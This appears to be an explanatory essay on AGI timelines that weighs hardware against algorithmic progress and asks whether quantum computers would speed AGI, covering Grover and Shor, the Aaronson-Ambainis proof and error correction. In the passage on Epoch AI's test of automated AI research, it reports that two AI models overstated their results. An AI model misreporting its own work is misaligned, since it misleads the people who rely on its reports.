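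Davidson thinks the effect is modest over the intervals at which companies measure progress. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. With compute held at the 2025 level, the gain is 2.5-fold. On a log scale, about a quarter of the reported progress came from the larger training run. If the share is a quarter, a hundredfold hardware gain would save about three years. The numbers in his example are invented too, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones.

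### The 2026 record of training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure, called "loss" or "log-perplexity", is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. On the company's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, those are typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematics problems.

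In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The supply of hardware did not speed up in the same way. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Each further tenfold increase in compute also normally reduces loss by less than the one before. Steady growth in compute with unchanged methods should therefore have produced a slowdown, so something else must have changed in 2026.

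Besides finding better ideas, a company can make progress by changing how it uses the machines it has. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving together. On this account, OpenAI had both unused ideas and unused compute, which its next few models used up. If its computing power had grown at the industry's current rate during those two years, it could have increased pretraining compute about sixfold without unusual purchases.

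OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. This explanation groups research with compute, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from each. Separating their effects would require the amount of compute used for each model and an estimate of how older methods would have performed with the same amount, neither of which has been published.

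Some people also doubt the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the later drop look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The test set is also small. But Microsoft's separately developed MAI-2 scored 0.819 on the same test, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI isn't the only company to have reached this range.

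### Progress that loss does not measure

Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens later in training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he also publishes the equivalent record for Anthropic there. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

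| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The difference came from reinforcement learning and letting the model reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.5, a larger model with better pretraining, scores only ten points higher than GPT-4o. A developer that put all its extra compute into pretraining would have made less progress than one that adopted the new approach.

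However, the new approach increases the need for compute, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of it and long reasoning adds to the amount used for every answer. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more compute for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. It is therefore hard to say how much of the faster progress since then came from the idea and how much from the computing power it made useful.

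The same difficulty affects METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because AI now helps with the research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could simply come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, the acceleration came from the spread of one idea, and there is less reason to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself.

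Some of the best evidence for the importance of ideas comes from Anthropic's disclosures about its training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, many of them far less. They include models that advanced the frontier of capability. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used less than five times the training compute of a model four years older. If training compute had grown fourfold a year over those four years, it would have increased 256-fold.

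The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But Vladimir Nesov comments there that, since the claim says "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's output, and its total excludes both the larger model's compute and the compute Anthropic used for experiments before it settled on a method. Anthropic's models show that a final training run needs less compute than many people assumed, but not how much compute it took to discover how to train them.

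### Whether research is limited by compute

Modern AI researchers find ideas largely by experiment. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work rather than on the final training runs of released models. The more a shortage of compute holds back these experiments, the more the 2.3-year estimate understates the value of a new machine.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Let a laboratory combine compute and research labour, each measured relative to today's level and equally important at the start:

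research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, is above 1, the two are substitutes, and increasing either one can keep raising output while the other stays fixed. They are complements if σ is below 1, and the scarcer one then limits output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited compute can at most double the output of a fixed group of researchers.

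In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how the companies' mix of compute and researchers changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. The basic version of their estimate put σ at about 2.6, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. In the formula above, a hundredfold increase in compute would then raise research output about 35-fold.

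Their other version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest current models. If a laboratory's compute and its best models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gave a σ close to zero, which makes compute and researchers almost perfect complements. For a laboratory that already has the right balance of the two, a hundredfold increase in either one alone would then add almost nothing. Data from four companies over ten years aren't enough to determine which version is right, and the two versions have opposite implications for how much a new machine would help.

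Methods whose value grows with scale support the second version. In the example based on Davidson's numbers, researchers limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP would see the new method perform worse than the old one and discard it. They would need a larger experiment to learn that the idea was good. AlexNet's designers were in a similar position until they had graphics cards.

Some valuable ideas do work on small machines. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight standard chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The hardware stayed the same, so the whole 33-fold gain came from better methods. At least one of these methods also worked at a much larger scale. METR notes that the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and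 Kimi K2 were trained with the contest's Muon optimizer, which determines how training adjusts a network's parameters.

Labor was the main cost METR counted. After interviewing two of the most active contributors, it estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The task was harder for the models because people had already found dozens of improvements, but the models ran out of good ideas while they still had money for many more experiments.

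Epoch AI's October 2026 test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, supports the same conclusion. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the gain from the human-designed training method it had to match, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The models that didn't know of it lacked good ideas, and a faster computer would mainly have let them test more bad ones. The result may soon be out of date, since OpenAI already credits AI with design work on its latest models.

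So a new machine would speed up the search for ideas most where researchers have plausible methods but lack the computing power to test them at full size. A laboratory that has already tried its best ideas would gain less, unless AI can supply new ones. A forecaster can't tell from the estimates of σ or from these small tests which of these situations the missing parts of AGI will resemble.

### What researchers said when asked

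AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers about the importance of hardware in surveys since 2016. In one question, it told respondents that the cost of computing had fallen 20-fold in a decade and asked how much less progress AI would have made if the cost had fallen only fivefold, about half as far on a log scale. Other versions asked what would have happened with half as much researcher effort, funding, work on training data, or progress in algorithms. Respondents considered hardware important, but they also gave substantial weight to the other inputs.

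The substitution model gives a figure for comparison. A 20-fold fall in cost is 1.3 orders of magnitude and a fivefold fall is 0.7, so the imagined world loses 0.6 orders of magnitude. At the rate Hernandez and Brown measured, algorithms add about 2.3 in a decade. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms were the only sources of progress, the world with less hardware would have made about a sixth less progress. A respondent who gave a much higher figure must have thought that cheap computing also encouraged spending or helped people find better methods.

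The answers don't show what share of progress came from hardware and what share came from ideas, because they needn't add up to 100%. If AI needs chips, data and clever people in fixed proportions, halving any one of them halves progress. Respondents were also guessing how a past decade would have gone under different conditions, which nobody can test. Their answers are useful mainly as evidence that, even before the largest training runs, people in the field saw hardware as one of several necessary inputs.

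### Whether hardware gains are running out

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that hardware progress is nearly over. He uses a stricter definition of AGI than usual, requiring it to do physical as well as intellectual work. But his main argument is about chips, and it starts from the fact that computation is physical. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and moving them takes more time and energy the further they travel, so faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data.

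Dettmers thinks graphics chips stopped improving much in basic performance for their price around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once. They added circuits specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers, placed faster memory beside the processor, and cut the precision of each number from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Each halving of precision allows roughly twice as many operations, but four bits can be halved only twice more. He expected improvements in connecting chips to run out soon too. Because steady gains in AI require exponential growth in resources, he concluded that scaling had perhaps a year or two left.

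Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the AI company Together AI, replied a week later that developers waste most of the hardware they have. According to Plushcap's *Research POV*, he says leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' theoretical performance. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports that he expects the next tenfold gain to come from designing software and hardware together. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two debated whether memory or poor software is the tighter limit.

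They could both be right, since much of the waste occurs while chips wait for data. Raising chip use from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, though nobody achieves 100%. In the substitution model, a fivefold gain saves about ten months. That is valuable, but a developer can get it only once, so it doesn't replace sustained growth.

Epoch AI's figures conflict with Dettmers's timing, because newer chips were still bringing large gains after the point at which he thought basic performance had stalled. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. It expects that pace to slow, and growth in chip sales has already fallen from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. Some of the remaining growth comes from building more chips, which companies can keep doing even if chips stop improving, as long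 as they can pay for them and find the electricity.

Even a complete halt in hardware progress would not by itself rule out AGI. With a millionfold gap and methods still improving threefold a year, the wait would rise from 6.9 years to 12.6. If half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute and stopped along with the hardware, the wait would be about 25 years. Dettmers's conclusion therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress needs growing compute, as well as on his physical arguments. The progress of 2026, some of it from models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, makes it hard to believe that methods stop improving when training runs stop growing.

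One reader objected that Dettmers had ignored analogue approaches such as memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. If Dettmers is right about conventional chips, an unconventional machine would matter more to a timeline. With ordinary hardware growth at zero, a one-time hundredfold gain that applied to all of AI's computation would shorten the timeline by 4.2 years instead of 2.3, because ordinary chips would not have caught up in the meantime.

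## What a larger quantum computer would speed up

A quantum computer does ordinary arithmetic far more slowly than a conventional chip. It gains speed from algorithms that take fewer steps, which researchers have found only for certain problems. It therefore would not do all of AI's computation a hundred times faster, a speedup that would bring AGI years closer.

### How interference produces an answer

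Physicists describe n qubits with 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for every possible string of n zeros and ones. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them. Measuring the qubits, however, yields only one string, at random, and the probability of each string is the square of the size of its amplitude. The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once comes from its ability to change all the amplitudes together, but leaves out this limit on measurement. If a programmer put a billion candidate answers into an equal superposition, tested them all together and then measured, she would learn only whether one random candidate worked, which a conventional computer can find out by picking a candidate at random and testing it.

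Quantum algorithms can do better because amplitudes can be negative, so different routes to the same string can cancel. One common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a qubit in state 0 into a superposition in which 0 and 1 both have an amplitude of 1/√2. It turns state 1 into the same superposition, except that the amplitude of 1 is negative. Applying the gate twice to a 0 gives:

amplitude of 0 = ½ + ½ = 1

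amplitude of 1 = ½ − ½ = 0

After one gate, a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. After two, it always gives 0 because the two routes to 1 cancel, an effect physicists call interference. An algorithm's designer has to make the wrong answers cancel without knowing which ones they are, and a large speedup usually requires some pattern in the problem.

### Speedups that depend on structure

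Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring large numbers exploits a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period can be enormous, and no known conventional method finds it quickly. A quantum computer can put a huge range of powers into superposition and use interference to cancel the outcomes that don't fit the period.

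Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* that Shor's algorithm and many other very large speedups rely on a promise about the input, such as a guarantee that it repeats. Only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs satisfy such a promise.

The list of problems with speedups this large is short. In *Before we start on quantum* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, names simulating quantum physics, finding hidden patterns in certain algebraic structures, and a few more specialised problems. He adds that the main difficulty has been finding speedups that hold for the whole of a practical task.

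Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm works even when the problem has no pattern to exploit. Suppose one of N candidates is right and can be recognised only by testing it. Every candidate's amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each step raises the right candidate's amplitude by up to about 2/√N, so it takes about 0.79 × √N steps to bring that amplitude close to 1. For a million candidates that is 785 steps, compared with an average of 500,000 tests for a conventional search. The gain is called quadratic because the conventional search takes roughly the square of the number of quantum steps. Four researchers proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better at this kind of search.

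Some problems lie between these extremes. In 2020 Aaronson, Shalev Ben-David, Robin Kothari and Avishay Tal proved a limit on the quantum speedup for yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible input. If a quantum algorithm can answer such a question by looking at its input T times, a conventional algorithm needs at most about T⁴ looks. Other researchers had already found a question that comes close to this limit. An exponential gain on a yes-or-no question is therefore possible only if some inputs are ruled out in advance or the algorithm is allowed to be wrong on some inputs.

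### Random inputs

In 2008, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that would settle what happens if an algorithm may be wrong on a small share of inputs. David Turturean, of the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), proved it in November 2026 with an AI system. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. PSI says only that the model is a non-public one from Anthropic, but UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies it as Claude Fable 5.2, to which Turturean had early access. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, and Infobae reports that two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check.

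The theorem concerns a quantum algorithm that looks at a long random string of bits T times and then answers yes with some probability. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that a conventional algorithm can estimate this probability to within ε, for all but a fraction δ of strings, with at most this many looks:

(4T)⁸ × ε⁻¹⁴ × δ⁻⁸

Researchers had known since 1998 that the probability of a yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string, with a degree of at most 2T. PSI gives a small example of such a polynomial:

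chance of yes = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is a bit, 0 or 1. A bit's influence is the squared change from flipping it, averaged over all inputs. Here bit 4 has an influence of 0.25, bit 3 has 0.01, and bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each. Reading bit 4 first narrows the range for the chance of a yes from 0.8 wide to 0.3 wide. Turturean proved that even with millions of bits, there is always one worth reading unless the polynomial is nearly constant, because some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of the variance divided by the degree. The conventional algorithm reads that bit, simplifies the polynomial and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant.

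This rules out exponential savings, but the limit is very loose. With ten quantum looks and both error allowances at 0.1, the limit is about 7 × 10³⁴ conventional looks. A second proof, in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026), covers yes-or-no problems that have an answer on only a fraction of inputs. Its limit grows with the sixth power of the number of quantum looks. If a problem has an answer on a tenth of all inputs and the algorithm may be wrong on a tenth of those, the limit for ten quantum looks is about 10¹⁰ conventional ones, up to a constant factor. A quantum computer could still save an enormous amount of work within either limit.

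The theorem does not cover several kinds of speedup. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that it has no effect on Shor's algorithm, whose inputs are far from random, or on the simulation of physics and chemistry. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a problem with random inputs where the task is to find a solution, and a quantum computer has an exponential advantage on it. When one computer scientist announced that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, Aaronson replied that the proof ruled out only a type of speedup that he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

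An AGI would also work with data full of patterns, such as photographs, sentences and computer programs, rather than random strings. Neural networks can learn from such data because of its patterns. But a pattern that conventional networks already exploit gives a quantum computer no advantage. A large speedup needs a pattern that interference can reveal and conventional methods can't find efficiently, like the period in Shor's algorithm. Nobody has shown that general intelligence involves such patterns, and ruling them out would require a design. The theorem makes it less plausible that a problem would get an exponential speedup just because it is difficult, but it doesn't settle whether AGI would get one.

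### When quantum search overtakes ordinary search

Grover's algorithm applies so widely that it might seem to avoid this uncertainty. A developer who doesn't know the design could let a quantum computer search for it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each step takes. Ignoring the factor of 0.79, a quantum search takes √N × (time per quantum step), while P conventional processors take N × (time per conventional step) / P. The two finish together after:

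break-even time = P × (quantum step)² / (conventional step)

Suppose a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and a conventional one takes 1 nanosecond. Against a single conventional processor, the quantum computer wins beyond 10¹² candidates, after about 1,000 seconds. Against a million processors, it wins only beyond 10²⁴ candidates, after about 30 years. Larger speedups give very different results:

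| Conventional processors | Quantum steps for N candidates | Break-even number of candidates | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(1/2) | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | N^(1/2) | 10²⁴ | 32 years |
| 1 million | N^(1/3) | 10¹⁸ | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | N^(1/4) | 10¹⁶ | 10 seconds |

Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding conventional ones does. If 100 quantum computers split a search evenly, each has a hundredth of the candidates but finishes only ten times sooner than one quantum computer searching them all.

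In 2021 Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google made detailed estimates of this kind that accounted for error correction. They concluded that quadratic speedups would give no advantage on early error-corrected machines unless error correction improved greatly. This held even if the machines' operations became more than ten times faster. Fourth-power speedups looked much more practical. In 2023 Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer compared an optimistic future quantum computer with a single modern graphics chip. They required an advantage within two weeks of computing and also found that a quadratic speedup was too small. The two studies made different assumptions about hardware, so their agreement is good evidence that Grover's algorithm won't be useful soon.

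A quantum computer could still become useful for this search if its steps were much faster. The break-even time is proportional to the square of the quantum step time, so making each step a hundred times faster would cut it from 32 years to about 28 hours. Speed matters more than size for this search. Extra qubits let the computer test more complicated candidates, but they shorten the search only if they also make the steps faster or let several searches run in parallel.

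Searching for an AI design is much harder than the example suggests. The example allows a nanosecond per test, enough time for about one operation, but training even a small network takes hours. If the quantum computer is a million times slower at the same work, a one-hour test would take 114 years, and a search needs many tests in sequence.

The test must also run inside the quantum computer, where ordinary programming methods don't work. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program can't inspect an intermediate value and then choose what to do next, because the value may be in superposition. It has to include the operations for every branch. It also can't discard temporary results, because that would disturb the interference, so it must keep them in extra qubits until it can undo the steps that produced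 them. Training is particularly awkward to run this way because it discards old parameter values at every update.

Partial feedback often shortens a search more than a quadratic speedup does. In the earlier example of a design with 100 yes-or-no choices, Grover's algorithm would need about 10¹⁵ steps to search every combination. An engineer who can settle the choices ten at a time would need about 10,000 conventional tests. Applying Grover's algorithm to each group of ten would reduce that number to about 250, but each test would be a million times slower, which far outweighs the 40-fold saving.

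A result from October 2026 weakens the case for quantum search on some problems. It refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis held that the time conventional computers need for the hardest cases grows exponentially with n. Since it is false, for any exponential growth rate, however small, some conventional algorithm does better once n is large enough. Grover's algorithm takes about 2^(n/2) steps to search all 2ⁿ combinations, so for large enough n it is slower than some conventional algorithm even if its steps are just as fast.

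Grover's proven advantage still holds, because it applies when an algorithm can only test candidates, without using any information about how the test works. The refutation also doesn't provide a better conventional way to search for AI designs. Turning such a search into 3-SAT adds roughly one variable for each elementary operation in the test, so with 40 design choices and a test of 10¹⁵ operations, the problem grows from 40 variables to about 10¹⁵. A method whose running time grows even slightly with that number could be hopelessly slow. Grover's algorithm would still need only about a million steps, though those would be far too slow in practice.

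### Training and running today's AI

Today's AI spends most of its computation on multiplying large blocks of numbers, and quantum computers could speed up some calculations on such blocks. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published an algorithm that solves certain systems of N linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N. Forty qubits have enough amplitudes to represent a trillion unknowns. But the speedup applies only if the equations have a suitable form, the data are already available in superposition, and the user doesn't need to see the whole solution.

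Loading the data can take longer than the calculation. At one token per microsecond, reading the 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens of usable public text would take almost ten years. A quantum memory that could look up many entries in superposition would help if the machine needed the same data repeatedly, but nobody has built one close to this scale.

Getting results out is also slow, since measuring 40 qubits yields at most 40 bits. Suppose a quantum computer had found the best values for a trillion network parameters, at 16 bits each. Reading them out would take at least 400 billion measurements. Each measurement destroys the superposition, so the machine would have to repeat the calculation every time. At one second per run, that would take more than 12,000 years. Hoefler and colleagues also identified slow input and output as a basic limit. They recommended quantum computers for problems that need a lot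 of computation but little data, whereas training a language model needs a lot of both.

Some apparent speedups disappeared when people looked harder for conventional algorithms. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any conventional one. Two years later Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm that was also exponentially faster than earlier conventional ones. The quantum algorithm assumed a special data structure for loading customers' preferences, and Tang showed that the same structure lets a conventional computer pick out the important entries by random sampling. She and others extended the method to several other machine learning problems. It works only for data that a few underlying patterns can summarise, so it doesn't remove every speedup in quantum linear algebra.

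Quantum neural networks avoid some of these problems because their adjustable parameters are settings of the machine's own operations, but they are difficult to train for a different reason. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large, randomly chosen quantum circuits, changing a parameter usually has almost no effect on the error, so the training procedure can't determine which way to adjust it. If the number of measurements needed to detect the effect doubles with each added qubit, a 50-qubit network needs about 10¹⁵ of them for one adjustment. Designers can avoid this by restricting the circuits, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues have argued that the restrictions known to work often also make the circuits easy to simulate on a conventional computer.

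The best recent claims of a quantum advantage in learning involve unusual tasks. In 2025 Google researchers trained quantum models to generate patterns that conventional computers are believed unable to produce efficiently, and tested the models on a 68-qubit processor. The researchers chose the patterns for their difficulty rather than their usefulness. Another 2025 experiment, led from the Technical University of Denmark, used entangled light to learn the noise in an optical system with almost a trillion times fewer measurements than a method without entanglement would need. This helps scientists who study quantum systems, but the advantage doesn't carry over to learning from text.

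A 2026 theoretical paper by Haimeng Zhao and colleagues comes closer to ordinary AI. They proved that a small quantum computer can classify very large sets of conventional data, while a conventional machine needs exponentially more memory to perform as well. The quantum computer reads the examples one at a time, which avoids storing all the data in quantum memory, but the advantage is mainly that the machine can be smaller. Their tests included film reviews, which AI developers already have enough conventional memory to sort, so the result would matter to AGI only if it extended to something they can't do now.

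Aaronson expects quantum computers to eventually bring modest benefits to machine learning, but thinks it will probably be a while before those benefits are worth having in practice. He is much harsher about companies that promise investors their quantum computers will greatly improve language models. No result so far lets developers train a current model faster, so a forecaster who expects AGI from present methods should assume a speedup factor of about 1 from quantum computers, or almost no speedup.

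### The machines in late 2026

Existing quantum computers are too small and make too many errors to run most of the algorithms expected to offer an advantage. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) puts their size at hundreds to thousands of qubits. Aaronson wrote in December 2025 that several types of hardware had passed 99.9% accuracy for operations on two qubits. The company Oxford Ionics had reached a record 99.99%, but Aaronson noted that nobody had shown this accuracy in a programmable system with dozens of qubits.

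At 99.9% accuracy per operation, a calculation with 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error. Large calculations can need far more operations. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* estimated in November 2026 that factoring the 2,048-bit numbers used in cryptography would take just under a billion Toffoli gates, which are among the most resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected machine.

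Long calculations therefore need error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across many physical ones. Repeated checks reveal errors without revealing the information itself. This helps only if the physical qubits are accurate enough, because otherwise adding more adds errors faster than error correction can remove them. In 2024 Google passed this accuracy threshold with a logical qubit made from 101 physical ones. Its error rate was about 0.14% per round of checks, and each increase in the size of the error-correcting code reduced errors by a factor of 2.14.

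A quantum computer with more accurate or better connected qubits can be more useful than one with twice as many. To reach one error in 10¹² rounds at the same rate of improvement, Google's code would need 28 more increases in size and about 8,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. If more accurate physical qubits made each increase cut the error rate tenfold, about 1,500 would be enough. IBM has designed a denser code that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, though it requires connections between distant qubits.

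Hardware progress in 2025 led Aaronson to take companies' ambitious schedules for 2028 and 2029 more seriously, though he says his views have not changed dramatically. In November 2025 he called it a "live possibility" that an error-corrected machine would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. He meant that it might factor 15, and he expected steady progress to larger numbers afterwards, at a speed he couldn't predict.

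Better algorithms are also reducing the size of the machine needed for useful calculations. In October 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 written specifications for eight quantum circuits and a program that checked and scored each attempt. Gu and colleagues report that in seven tasks the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* gives reductions in the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, ranging from 4.1-fold for a chemistry routine to more than 9,100-fold for a decoder used in an optimisation algorithm. The decoder's qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395.

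The eighth task was a form of division used to attack elliptic-curve cryptography. In a 53-hour run, Claude found a way to recover the program's earlier choices from the numbers, so the circuit no longer had to store those choices. One version uses 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier design, but 12% more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that this is a trade-off, since other earlier designs used fewer gates but many more qubits.

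Google DeepMind reported similar work in November. According to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*, DeepMind's agents made one nuclear fusion calculation 11.8 times more efficient and reduced its memory from 5,650 to 4,338 error-corrected qubits. At 1,500 physical qubits each, the calculation would still need more than six million physical qubits. The agents also made one implementation of Grover's algorithm 2.57 times more efficient. If every step of the search in the earlier example ran 2.57 times faster, the break-even time against a million processors would fall from 32 years to about five.

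These improvements can accumulate for a long time. The Vanguard USA reports that the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate FeMoco, a cluster of atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, fell from about 50 trillion in 2017 to about 340 million, an almost 150,000-fold reduction without any change in hardware. A forecast based on today's gate counts could therefore predict useful quantum computers much too late. But the gains so far are mainly in chemistry, physics, optimisation and number theory. They could help AI indirectly, for example if better simulations of materials led to better chips, but manufacturers would then need years to put a new material into production. For now, AI is speeding up the development of useful quantum computers more than quantum computers are speeding up progress toward AGI.

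### Arguments that AGI needs quantum physics

A quantum computer would help reproduce the brain's work only if that work contained a problem with a quantum speedup, and a high operation count is no evidence of that. Dettmers, who argued in 2025 that conventional chips had almost stopped improving, had earlier considered quantum computing the only route to AGI. In a 2015 essay he put the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, the top of the range of estimates. If chips stop improving far short of what AGI needs, some other kind of machine looks necessary. But a quantum computer can't supply 10²¹ ordinary arithmetic operations a second, whereas half a million conventional chips at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each could.

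In a 2020 report, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter tried to speed up universal prediction, the method behind AIXI that considers every possible program. They used quantum algorithms to estimate the probabilities in a version that favours fast programs. They expected that a substantial speedup would help in building approximations of AIXI. The main obstacle they found was that many of the probabilities are so small that the error in an estimate can exceed the probability itself, unless the computer repeats the calculation a very large number of times.

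A quadratic speedup would not make the full search practical either. It would reduce a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs to about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The same number of steps would cover programs twice as long, whereas a conventional machine a hundred times faster would add less than seven bits. But the program length that conventional machines can search is so far below what AGI would need that doubling it would not be enough.

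The physicist Roger Penrose has made a more radical argument, beginning with *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't come from following any fixed set of rules, and no computer can reproduce it. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know their own reasoning is consistent, and they don't. People make mistakes, and a computer program can also make informal judgements that it can't prove.

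AI's record in mathematics is also a problem for Penrose's argument. A model running on conventional chips proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which specialists had tried to prove for years. This suggests that much of the work AGI would have to do doesn't require non-computable physics. Penrose could answer that the model doesn't understand what it proved, but if AGI is defined by ability, the system only has to be able to do the work.

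Even if Penrose is right, a larger quantum computer won't help. A conventional computer can simulate any quantum computer, although possibly with an exponential slowdown, so a quantum computer can't compute anything that a conventional one can't. Penrose proposed that superpositions collapse through a process involving gravity that physicists don't yet understand. In the 1990s, he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. On their theory, AGI would require a machine that uses the same process.

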